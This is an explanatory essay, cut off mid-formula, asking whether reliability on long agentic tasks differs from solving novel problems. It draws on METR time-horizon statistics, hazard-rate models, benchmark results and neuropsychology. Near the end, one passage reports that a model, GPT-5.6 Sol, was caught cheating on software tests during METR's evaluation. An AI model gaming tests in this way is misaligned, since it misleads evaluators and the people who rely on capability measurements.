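# Is reliability on multi-day agentic work a different capability from solving novel problems?

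## What counts as routine multi-day work, and what counts as a novel problem?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reads the results until it judges the task finished. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He said Anthropic's model Claude had helped him a great deal in finding it. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That same month OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of a hundred everyday computer errands, but passed only 62.5% of its attempts.

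Results like these have led people to ask whether staying reliable over days of routine work is a different capability from solving problems that nobody has shown the system how to solve. The apparent size of the gap depends partly on who chooses the routine tasks. TRT Haber's *OpenAI yapay zekanın gündelik insan görevlerindeki başarı sonuçlarını açıkladı* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks.

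### Agents and the software around them

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, which developers call the harness (or scaffold), gives the model its tools, runs the loop and controls what text goes into the model at each step. A model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. A job of several days will usually overflow the window, so the harness has to drop or summarise the older material.

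A score on an agent test therefore measures a model and its harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes how much each contributes to the ability to do long tasks as one of the most consequential open measurement problems in the field. So a claim that agents lack some capability needs to specify whether the model itself lacks it or lacks it only in that harness.

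### What makes a task long

The best-known measure of a task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

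A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on roughly a third, fails every time on another third and is inconsistent on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always completes from the ones it never does. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and the need for an unfamiliar method could plausibly be another cause of failure.

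As of May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most office work because they are self-contained and well specified, and have success criteria that a program can check.

A long-horizon task is one connected piece of work with many dependent steps that nobody could split into independent short tasks. METR's test is whether the work splits easily into independent pieces. By that test, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of a model) could do them side by side. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the earlier attempts were.

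This test is stricter than the practice of some benchmarks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, count length in actions: the intrinsic horizon of a task, written H\*, is the smallest number of effective actions with which an ideal agent could complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, from the search to the checkout. An agent that flails through fifty actions on a simple task like this is failing repeatedly at something short. To get longer tasks, Wang and colleagues stretch short ones. In their operating-system and database tasks they insert extra steps that the agent cannot skip, such as permission checks. In their web and robot tasks they instead join k independent tasks into one, which gives a length of

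H\*(joined) = H\*₁ + H\*₂ + … + H\*ₖ + ε

where ε counts the extra actions needed to juggle the parts, such as checking that stacking the cubes has not knocked over a cylinder. By METR's test only the ε makes the joined task long, and the rest is several short tasks in a row. An agent that does worse on joined tasks has had more chances to fail, which is weaker evidence of trouble with dependent steps than a decline on the tasks with inserted steps would be.

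Task length is also easy to confuse with context length and long-term memory. Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's horizon (how many sequential steps it requires) from a model's context length (how much text it can attend to at once) and a system's long-term memory (whether information from one step or session remains available in a later one). Each can vary without the others. A harness can get a model with a small context window through a long task by summarising earlier steps. A model with a very large window may still retain nothing between sessions, and an assistant that stores a user's preferences has long-term memory even if it never does a long task.

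When an agent fails at multi-day work, the fault may lie with the model or with the harness. Suppose a manager tells an agent on Monday never to email a certain client, and on Wednesday the agent emails the client. The model may have had the instruction in its context window but given it too little weight. Or the harness may have dropped the instruction from a summary on Tuesday, or started Wednesday's session with no record of Monday. The client can't tell these cases apart. But a better harness could prevent the last two without any change to the model, so we learn much about the model's own reliability only from the first case.

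### Two senses of "novel"

Work is routine if the worker knows its goal and methods in advance, however long it takes. A problem is novel if neither the solver's instructions nor its training supplied a method for solving it. Both definitions are relative to the solver, whereas in everyday talk "novel" often means that nobody has solved the problem yet. A textbook theorem can be novel to a student who has never met the technique behind its proof, and much of the method for solving an open problem can already be published.

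Some celebrated mathematical results are mixed in this way. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. But Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's system and a rival team using AI on closely related problems both relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed.

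OpenAI's later proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, stands on firm mathematical footing builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought Balaban's programme was very complicated but saw no obvious obstacle in it. He told Mint, in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, that with ten Balabans the proof would have been finished by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed open mainly because it needed more labour, not more ideas, and solving it took sustained effort as well as invention. Such work falls between routine and novel, because even with a strategy somebody still has to close the gaps.

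The boundary of routine work is similarly unclear. METR points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge that a newcomer lacks. A firm's month-end procedure is routine for its accountant but may be novel for an agent until someone explains it. Outsiders also rarely know what a model was trained on, so they often have to guess whether a task was novel to it.

Even with fuzzy edges, length and novelty can vary independently:

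| | Routine | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Buy wireless headphones for under $200 | Solve a one-hour maths problem that turns on a trick the solver has never met |
| **Long** | Produce office documents from information scattered across several days of messages | Settle the Navier–Stokes problem |

The long routine task is like those in OdysseyBench, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model outperforms the newer GPT-5 model* describes as a set of 602 office tasks across word-processing, spreadsheet, PDF, email and calendar software. For the long novel task, OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, according to a statement Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Many agents took part, so neither the hours nor the message count gives the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

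*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, so it counts as long, novel work, like Navier–Stokes. ShellBench's errands include choosing a restaurant that suits every guest at a dinner, which is much closer to short, routine work like buying headphones. The popular contrast is therefore between success on long, novel work and failure on short, routine work, which length alone cannot explain.

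### Ability and consistency

A single pass rate does not show whether an agent cannot do a task or can do it only sometimes. Two other scores help distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance p of success, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k would be p^k. With p at 62.5% and three attempts, these would be about 95% and 24%. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports much closer figures for GPT-6 Astra, 75.1% and 48.8%. The model completed roughly half the tasks in all three attempts and failed about a quarter in all three. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining quarter, and Koc warns that some of this variation may come from the grading. Most of the shortfall therefore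 seems to come from tasks that the model reliably fails.

### What would show two capabilities

Two tasks can differ greatly without requiring different capabilities. A typist who makes one slip in every thousand keystrokes will usually type a postcard without errors but almost never a novel, though the skill is the same. Koc notes that agents often chose the right restaurant but left out the files that supported the choice, and he concludes that retrieving information, reasoning about it and preserving it are "different capabilities". The runs do show that an answer can meet one requirement and miss another, but the same happens when a student who knows the material forgets to show the working, so this doesn't by itself establish that the capabilities are different.

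Better evidence for two capabilities would come in four forms, each a matter of degree.

A system that is strong at novel problems and weak at long routine work is only weak evidence that the two are different capabilities, since the routine work might simply be harder. A second system with the opposite profile would make the evidence much stronger. The same systems also have to take both tests under similar conditions. The Riemann proof and ShellBench don't meet that standard, because Alpöge steered Claude towards approaches he thought promising, whereas the ShellBench models worked without human guidance.

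Scores across many systems can also help show whether the two abilities differ. If every model that gains on novel problems gains equally on long routine work, one underlying ability explains the results more simply than two. A newer model that falls behind an older one on routine work hints that there are two. On the harder half of OdysseyBench, OpenAI's o3 completed 61.26% of tasks in 2025, while the newer GPT-5 completed only 55.96%. But The Decoder points out that the researchers did not specify GPT-5's reasoning settings. A single pair of models also can't establish a pattern.

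Experiments can show more than correlations can. If a change to a model's training improved long routine work without changing its performance on novel problems, the two would have to depend on at least partly different things. A gain from changing the harness is harder to interpret, because it may show only that the old harness was losing information, as with the forgotten instruction about the client.

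Finally, agents could fail at routine multi-day work and at novel problems for different reasons. Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 attempts at tasks of increasing length and had a language model label what went wrong in the failed ones. On a check of 40 attempts, its labels agreed closely with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the dominant causes. The study compares short tasks with long ones, so it doesn't directly test whether routine and novel tasks fail differently. It may even be evidence against a clean separation, because novel problems also require planning, which means deciding which steps to take.

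## Why do some people see two capabilities and others one?

Most of the disagreement rests on arguments about what each kind of work demands, and the people making them seldom had measurements. Several of these arguments prove less than they first appear to, and two of the best-known arguments for separate capabilities put the boundary in different places.

### Never failing and succeeding once

Solving a novel problem takes only one successful attempt, provided somebody can recognise it. A mathematician who tries a hundred approaches has solved the problem if one of them works. In routine work every failure matters, so an accountant who files ninety-nine correct tax returns and one wrong one still has a client facing a penalty. If whatever improves a system's best attempts does little for its worst ones, the two kinds of work call for different capabilities.

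Hardly anyone would dispute the difference in rewards. The argument depends on the claim that best and worst attempts improve separately, and the usual support for it comes from self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that reliability is a "march of nines". Getting a system to work 90% of the time takes a certain amount of effort. Getting it to 99% takes the same amount again, and so does getting it to 99.9%. If each nine costs c units of work, the failure rate after w units is

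failure rate = 10^(−w/c)

which keeps falling but never reaches zero. Karpathy reckons that his team got through two or three nines in five years. A truck at Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself in 1986, and he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo in about 2014, yet in October 2025 he still didn't consider the problem solved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew the same comparison in 2023. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes him saying that his Tesla looked as if it did everything but still had a long way to go in reliability.

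This is a good reason to expect a long delay between an impressive demonstration and a dependable product. But 90%, 99% and 99.9% reliability are all points on one scale. A system that is 90% reliable could be good enough for discovery, where it can try many times, and nowhere near good enough for payroll. A difference in how much reliability each task requires could then explain the contrast, without a second capability.

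Whether the march of nines supports the one-capability view also depends on which failures remain as reliability improves. Karpathy says that a product meets "different pockets of behavior that need patching" once it leaves the demonstration. A pocket that nobody anticipated is a small novel problem. If most of the remaining failures are like that, reliability comes from coping with novelty, which supports the one-capability view. The two-capability view gains support if most of them are mistakes on familiar tasks. The analogy with cars doesn't show which kind of failure is more common.

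### Clever models as poor employees

Patel (2025) made a different case in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on jobs like tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, and he rated them five out of ten. In his view, what makes people useful at work, more than raw intelligence, is mainly that they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one, who has never touched the instrument. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever later agreed with him that this missing ability, called continual learning, is important, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

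The argument identifies something that the systems of 2025 lacked, but it is less clear whether that is a separate capability. Patel's own examples were short tasks, so his trouble with them didn't come from a failure to stay on course for days. The harness also caused some of the forgetting. Patel describes the coding agent Claude Code undoing an improvement they had worked out together, because the harness's summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

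Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap was one of degree. He thought models were worse than people at judging whether they had done something well and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. On most useful tasks, he thought the main obstacle was something other than learning on the job. In software engineering, for instance, models usually fell short because they were bad agents or were confused. He also pointed out that people who do well on quick tests of intelligence tend to learn well from slow feedback too, whereas AI systems are relatively worse at learning from slow feedback, so the link between the two abilities in people may not hold for AI.

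Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with much of the essay but expected flexible learning on the job to arrive sooner. He thinks AI systems that outdo human programmers will speed up the research needed to produce it. That forecast assumes that AI systems can have one ability without the other for a while, and that the first will help to develop the second.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

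The AI researcher François Chollet offered a more theoretical version of the distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines skill as how well a system performs a given task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, taking into account the knowledge its designers built in, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old. With enough training data, developers can train a system to a very high level of skill at almost any fixed task, so skill alone reveals little about intelligence. Given these definitions, it is natural to treat routine work as a test of skill and novel problems as a test of intelligence.

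Patel's argument doesn't fit this scheme. He thinks everyday work requires the ability to improve from a small amount of experience, which he finds missing in AI office workers. Chollet would call that ability intelligence and group it with solving novel problems. If Patel is right about what makes employees dependable, someone's first month at a new firm is in effect a novel problem spread over many small tasks, and everyday work and novel problems depend on the same ability.

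Solving a famous problem also doesn't demonstrate intelligence in Chollet's sense. A system might solve one through vast training on mathematics and an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took millions of messages and relied on an existing strategy, so the system that produced it could be highly skilled but only ordinarily efficient.

### How one practitioner changed his mind

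Reports from people who use these systems are also weak evidence, partly because they go out of date so quickly. When Karpathy spoke to Patel in October 2025, he had just released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot. Coding agents had been little help with it. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. He found them good at boilerplate and poor at code that nobody had written before. People now draw the opposite contrast, that AI handles novel problems and stumbles on routine ones.

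Andrej Karpathy's view changed within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. Willison (2026) quotes him crediting the newer models with higher quality, "long-term coherence and tenacity". If quality and persistence did rise sharply together, that slightly favors the view that they are one capability, but this is one programmer's impression of a few weeks.

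### What long projects have in common with hard problems

People who see one capability argue that few jobs lasting several days stay routine throughout, so a worker who can't handle unfamiliar problems will eventually get stuck. For example, a month-end procedure might cover only invoices in dollars and euros, and on the third day an invoice arrives in another currency. This shows that long work requires some problem-solving, but not that problem-solving is enough, since some people who are brilliant at solving problems rarely finish long projects.

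A related argument is that noticing a mistaken assumption is itself an inference. Suppose an agent assumes on Monday that a set of sales figures includes tax, and a receipt on Wednesday shows that it doesn't. The agent has to see the conflict, work out which belief is wrong and then correct every table that relied on it. The first two steps take the sort of reasoning that mathematics constantly requires, while the third is mostly follow-through. But an agent might answer correctly at once if asked whether the figures included tax, yet never raise the question itself. According to The Decoder, Karpathy complained even after his change of mind that models made wrong assumptions and kept building on them without checking. His complaint is equally consistent with models being unable to draw the inference and with their not looking for the conflict.

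A model that can produce a long, valid proof can't be generally incapable of respecting many constraints at once, because each step must meet the exact conditions of every result it uses, and a single violation can invalidate the whole proof. But a proof's constraints are explicit, and a proof assistant (software that checks each logical step) can reject faulty versions until the author gets it right. An office worker's constraints may include a remark that a manager made once, in passing, and nothing rejects an email that ignores it. So the proof is good evidence that a model can respect many constraints when something exposes its violations, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when nothing does.

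Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That single weakness could cause many failures, including the trouble models have with Karpathy's unusual code and with an unusual invoice. But if models generalise poorly, it is harder to explain why AI has solved open problems in mathematics, unless something about mathematics makes up for the weakness.

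### The human precedent

Psychologists found a similar puzzle in people. Some patients with frontal lobe damage do well on intelligence tests but can't manage their daily lives. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a 2022 review, describes an accountant known as EVR who lost parts of his frontal cortex on both sides. His IQ remained above 130, but he could no longer do his job properly, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours.

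Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, measured this kind of failure in three patients with injuries involving the prefrontal cortex. They used two tests, one of them the Multiple Errands Test, in which the patients had to fit several simple but open-ended tasks into 15 to 30 minutes. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains that standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to juggle competing tasks.

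All three patients had severe difficulty, and they typically spent too long on one task. Yet all three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients couldn't reactivate an earlier intention after a delay when nothing in front of them signalled it. An agent fails in a similar way when it emails a client on Wednesday even though Monday's instruction not to is still in its context window.

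*Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) favours the view that there is one capability. It examines goal neglect, in which people disregard a requirement they have understood. In the test, as described in *Binet's Error*, pairs of letters and digits flash past, and participants have to report the letters on one side, ignore the digits and switch sides on a cue. Participants often fail to follow the rules, even though strict checks ensure that they understand and remember them. Duncan and colleagues found that this neglect is closely associated with low fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They proposed that general intelligence, or g, largely reflects the frontal lobes' control functions.

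On that account, the high IQs of frontal patients are partly misleading. Many intelligence tests also measure accumulated knowledge, which can survive an injury that reduces fluid intelligence. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues later found, in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), that the ability to keep following new rules correlates more strongly with fluid intelligence than several standard measures of working memory do. The load depended on the total complexity of the instructions, even when participants needed only a small part of them at any one moment.

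Later comparisons suggest that both sides were partly right. *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2013) summarises the group's earlier study of frontal patients, in which lower g entirely explained poor scores on some classic tests, such as listing words quickly or sorting cards by a rule, but did not fully explain trouble with multitasking. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where loss of fluid intelligence predicted deficits on several classic tests but not on a more lifelike task.

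*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* hints at the opposite profile. It compared 36 patients with 42 healthy people and found that the patients had lower fluid intelligence, but it found no difference in multitasking. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The division between the types of test is also uncertain. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* compared just over 80 people and found that frontal patients were still worse at listing words after a correction for fluid intelligence.

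It is also doubtful that these patients kept the ability to solve novel problems and lost only the ability to do routine work. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect with frontal damage who scored average or better on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs, so his trouble extended to invention. In humans, the boundary may therefore run between work with clear rules, such as a proof, and work that people have to organise for themselves, such as a morning of errands.

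This evidence doesn't settle the question for language models. The errand tests lasted half an hour at most, and an intelligence test is very different from an open problem in mathematics. People with brain injuries can lose one ability and keep much of another, but a model's internal workings may not divide in the same way. The link between goal neglect and fluid intelligence is also hard to apply to models. It was found in people, who have broadly similar brains and haven't practised millions of times for one of the two tests, whereas a developer can give a model that sort of practice.

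### Three hypotheses

One hypothesis is that there are two capabilities, so a system could improve a lot at one and only a little at the other even with equally good training and tools for both. Another is that there is one capability, and that ordinary office work is often harder than it looks because it has many requirements, few of them written down. A third also assumes one capability but attributes the uneven results to whether a checker exists, what the developers trained the model on, and what the harness preserves.

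Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives a reason to take the third seriously. He argues a model can practise a task if it can restart the task, make many attempts quickly and receive an automatic score for each. Mathematics meets all three conditions, but running an office for a week meets them badly because nobody can unsend the emails and each attempt takes too long. Patel makes a similar point about training agents to use computers, where an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it did the job right. It is also hard to tell from a single score at the end which of the many steps were good.

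*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) cites how AI companies train their models as further evidence that the models can't learn on the job. If they could, it argues, companies wouldn't need to train them beforehand in skills like making PowerPoint slides. This evidence is only suggestive, because teaching a skill once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

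The hypotheses make different predictions:

| Evidence | Two capabilities | One capability, different difficulty | One capability, different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of many systems | Some systems excel only at novel problems, others only at long routine work | Systems rank in much the same order on both | Rankings follow each developer's training and harness |
| Training on long routine work | Routine work improves, novel problems barely change | Both improve | The gap narrows as routine work gets comparable practice |
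| Equally good checkers, practice and harnesses for both | A gap remains even between equally difficult tasks | A gap remains until the tasks are equally difficult | The gap mostly disappears |
| Causes of failure | Different for the two kinds of work | Similar, but more frequent on harder tasks | Concentrated where nothing checks the work or information gets lost |

Some results would fit more than one explanation. Scores might rise together because they reflect a single ability, or because developers are improving everything at once. The research institute Epoch AI calls these possibilities a "deep" and a "contingent" world. Difficulty is also hard to measure independently. If an errand counts as harder than a theorem only because agents fail at it more often, the difficulty hypothesis can explain any result. Testing it requires another measure, such as how often skilled people fail at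 the same errand.

Training makes it harder to distinguish two capabilities from one capability under different conditions. A model with years' worth of practice at proofs and almost none at office work may lack the second skill, whatever harness it runs in. Comparable practice and feedback should bring its office work up to the level of its proofs if the gap comes from different conditions, but should leave some of the gap if there are two capabilities.

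## Do long tasks fail because small errors accumulate?

Agents may fail at long tasks because small errors accumulate, as a typist who makes an occasional slip can't type a whole novel without errors. If so, their failures on multi-day work are poor evidence that they lack a capability. METR's success rates at different task lengths can help test this explanation, but they fit others too.

### The arithmetic of small errors

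Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, and that one wrong step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

success = p^n

Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can finish at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 693 steps. The feasible task is ten times longer, though someone watching the agent take a few steps would hardly notice the improvement in accuracy. If the agent has to finish 99% of its tasks instead of half, they can be only one step long at 99% accuracy and ten steps long at 99.9%.

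The steps don't have to be independent for errors to compound. Cozmin Ududec, in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, writes the chance of success as a product of conditional probabilities:

success = π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ

where πᵢ is the chance of doing step i well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough. This holds for any task in which every step is necessary. If the πs stay about the same throughout, success falls exponentially with length. It falls more slowly if later steps are safer, and faster if early decisions make later steps harder.

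Real agents can also undo some of their mistakes. A coding agent that introduces a bug may see a test fail, read the error message and fix the bug. If the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, only the rest compound, and the formula needs an effective value of p:

effective p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right and repairs nothing. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore counts only "unrecoverable" errors, those that leave the final answer wrong. No known method catches every error, so some errors still accumulate. Their effect also depends on how the task is graded. One unrepaired bug can make a game fail if every level has to work, but not if only 80% of the levels do.

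Error repair is the most plausible place to find a separate capability, because two agents that are equally good at single steps might differ greatly in how often they notice their own mistakes. But the repair rate r also depends on the agent's environment. An agent can repair far more of its errors when a proof assistant flags them than when nothing does.

### A constant risk of failure

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding model to METR's data. METR measures tasks in human time, so he assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. A constant hazard produces the same curve as radioactive decay,

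S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. He judged that his curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one parameter fewer.

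Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that an agent must get through one after another, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

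METR's original results also fit the idea of a single improving ability, because the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Ududec finds this puzzling, because succeeding four times in five sounds much harder than succeeding half the time. In the version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) on the website of the research group Forethought, Ord explains that if developers halve a constant hazard, the horizon doubles at every success rate. One steady improvement would therefore produce both trends. If reliability were a separate capability, the 80% horizon could have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon.

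The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve. According to a METR (2026) note on the limitations of its original study, the two estimates are not fully independent. The curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it does no worse on easy ones.

### A falling risk

Many hazards change over time. Newborns run a high risk of dying, while those who survive infancy can expect decades of low risk. Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which allows for such changes:

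S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ is the task length at which the success rate has fallen to just over a third, and κ determines the shape of the curve. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for machine parts that wear out, and if κ is below 1, it falls. At κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

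Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model and for people. His estimate for people was about 0.37, while the best models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but he found no link between a model's size and its κ.

Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He describes the models' κ values as clustered around 0.6, with little change over the years, and attributes the growth in horizons to changes in λ.

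Hamilton suggests that people correct their errors better than models do, so someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. If that is right, it would be the best evidence in METR's statistics for two separate capabilities. Developers would have spent years improving λ while barely changing κ, on which people still differ from models.

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. METR's human curve pools people of differing skill, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a pool would show a falling hazard even if each person's hazard were constant. METR also notes that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and early failures of that kind would also push κ down. Hamilton himself warns against reading too much into two correlated estimates from limited data.

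A low κ is also an odd measure of reliability, because for a given 50% horizon it means more success on tasks longer than the horizon but less on shorter ones. If two workers have the same horizon, but one has κ = 0.6 and the other κ = 0.37, the first succeeds on about 20% of tasks four times as long as the horizon and the second on about 31%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the first succeeds 84% of the time and the second 74%.

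### The gap between 50% and 80%

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. On a Weibull curve, its horizon at success rate s is

T = T₅₀ × (ln(s) / ln(0.5))^(1/κ)

METR's own curve, the log-logistic, has a different formula:

T = T₅₀ × (1/s − 1)^(1/β)

where β measures how steeply success falls with length. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope in the original suite was about 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The three curves agree at 12 hours and diverge as the standard rises:

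| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 52 min | about 10 min |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds |
| Log-logistic, average slope | 2 h 25 min | about 3½ min |

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by the statistician Alexander Barry, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, shorter than any of the three curves predicts. A business that needs work done right four times in five could therefore delegate only tasks much shorter than the model's 50% horizon.

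Barry shows that much of this gap comes from failures on very easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. He replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with a perfect record. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Errors in the estimated task lengths also tend to lower the 80% horizon.

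A model that fails a two-minute task hasn't had time to accumulate many errors, so some of its unreliability isn't caused by task length. People also fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, according to research that Barry mentions.

At 99% the choice of curve matters even more. Hamilton found that the Weibull and the log-logistic each fitted seven of the models better, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Yet Ord says that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. The difference depends on the slopes, and in the table it is about sixfold. The shallow curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6 would itself give a 99% horizon of only about 20 seconds. METR says in its note that nobody can fit horizons at this level with the present tasks. Doing so would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with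 far fewer than one in a hundred broken or wrongly marked.

The data are no firmer for very long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's current suite, 31 should take people eight hours or more, and none is longer than 30 hours. Human times were measured for five of those 31 and estimated for the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, and METR treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

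When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of the values reliable. These statistics therefore cover roughly the first two working days of a project, so any claim about a week of work is extrapolation.

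### Tasks that agents always fail

A falling hazard means that agents succeed on four-hour tasks more often than their success on two-hour tasks would imply if the hazard were constant. It doesn't directly show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because METR's curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones and use only whether each run passed, not when it went wrong.

METR found that tasks split evenly between those GPT-5 always completes, those it never completes and those with mixed results, which suggests another explanation. If every task had been a fair coin toss, GPT-5 would have passed all six attempts on one task in 64 and failed all six on another one in 64, so about 97% of the tasks would have shown mixed results. Random slips at a uniform rate can't produce the split METR found.

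A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the overall hazard fall even when nothing changes during any run. Imagine a test in which half of the tasks at every length have a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The overall success rate is

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/16)

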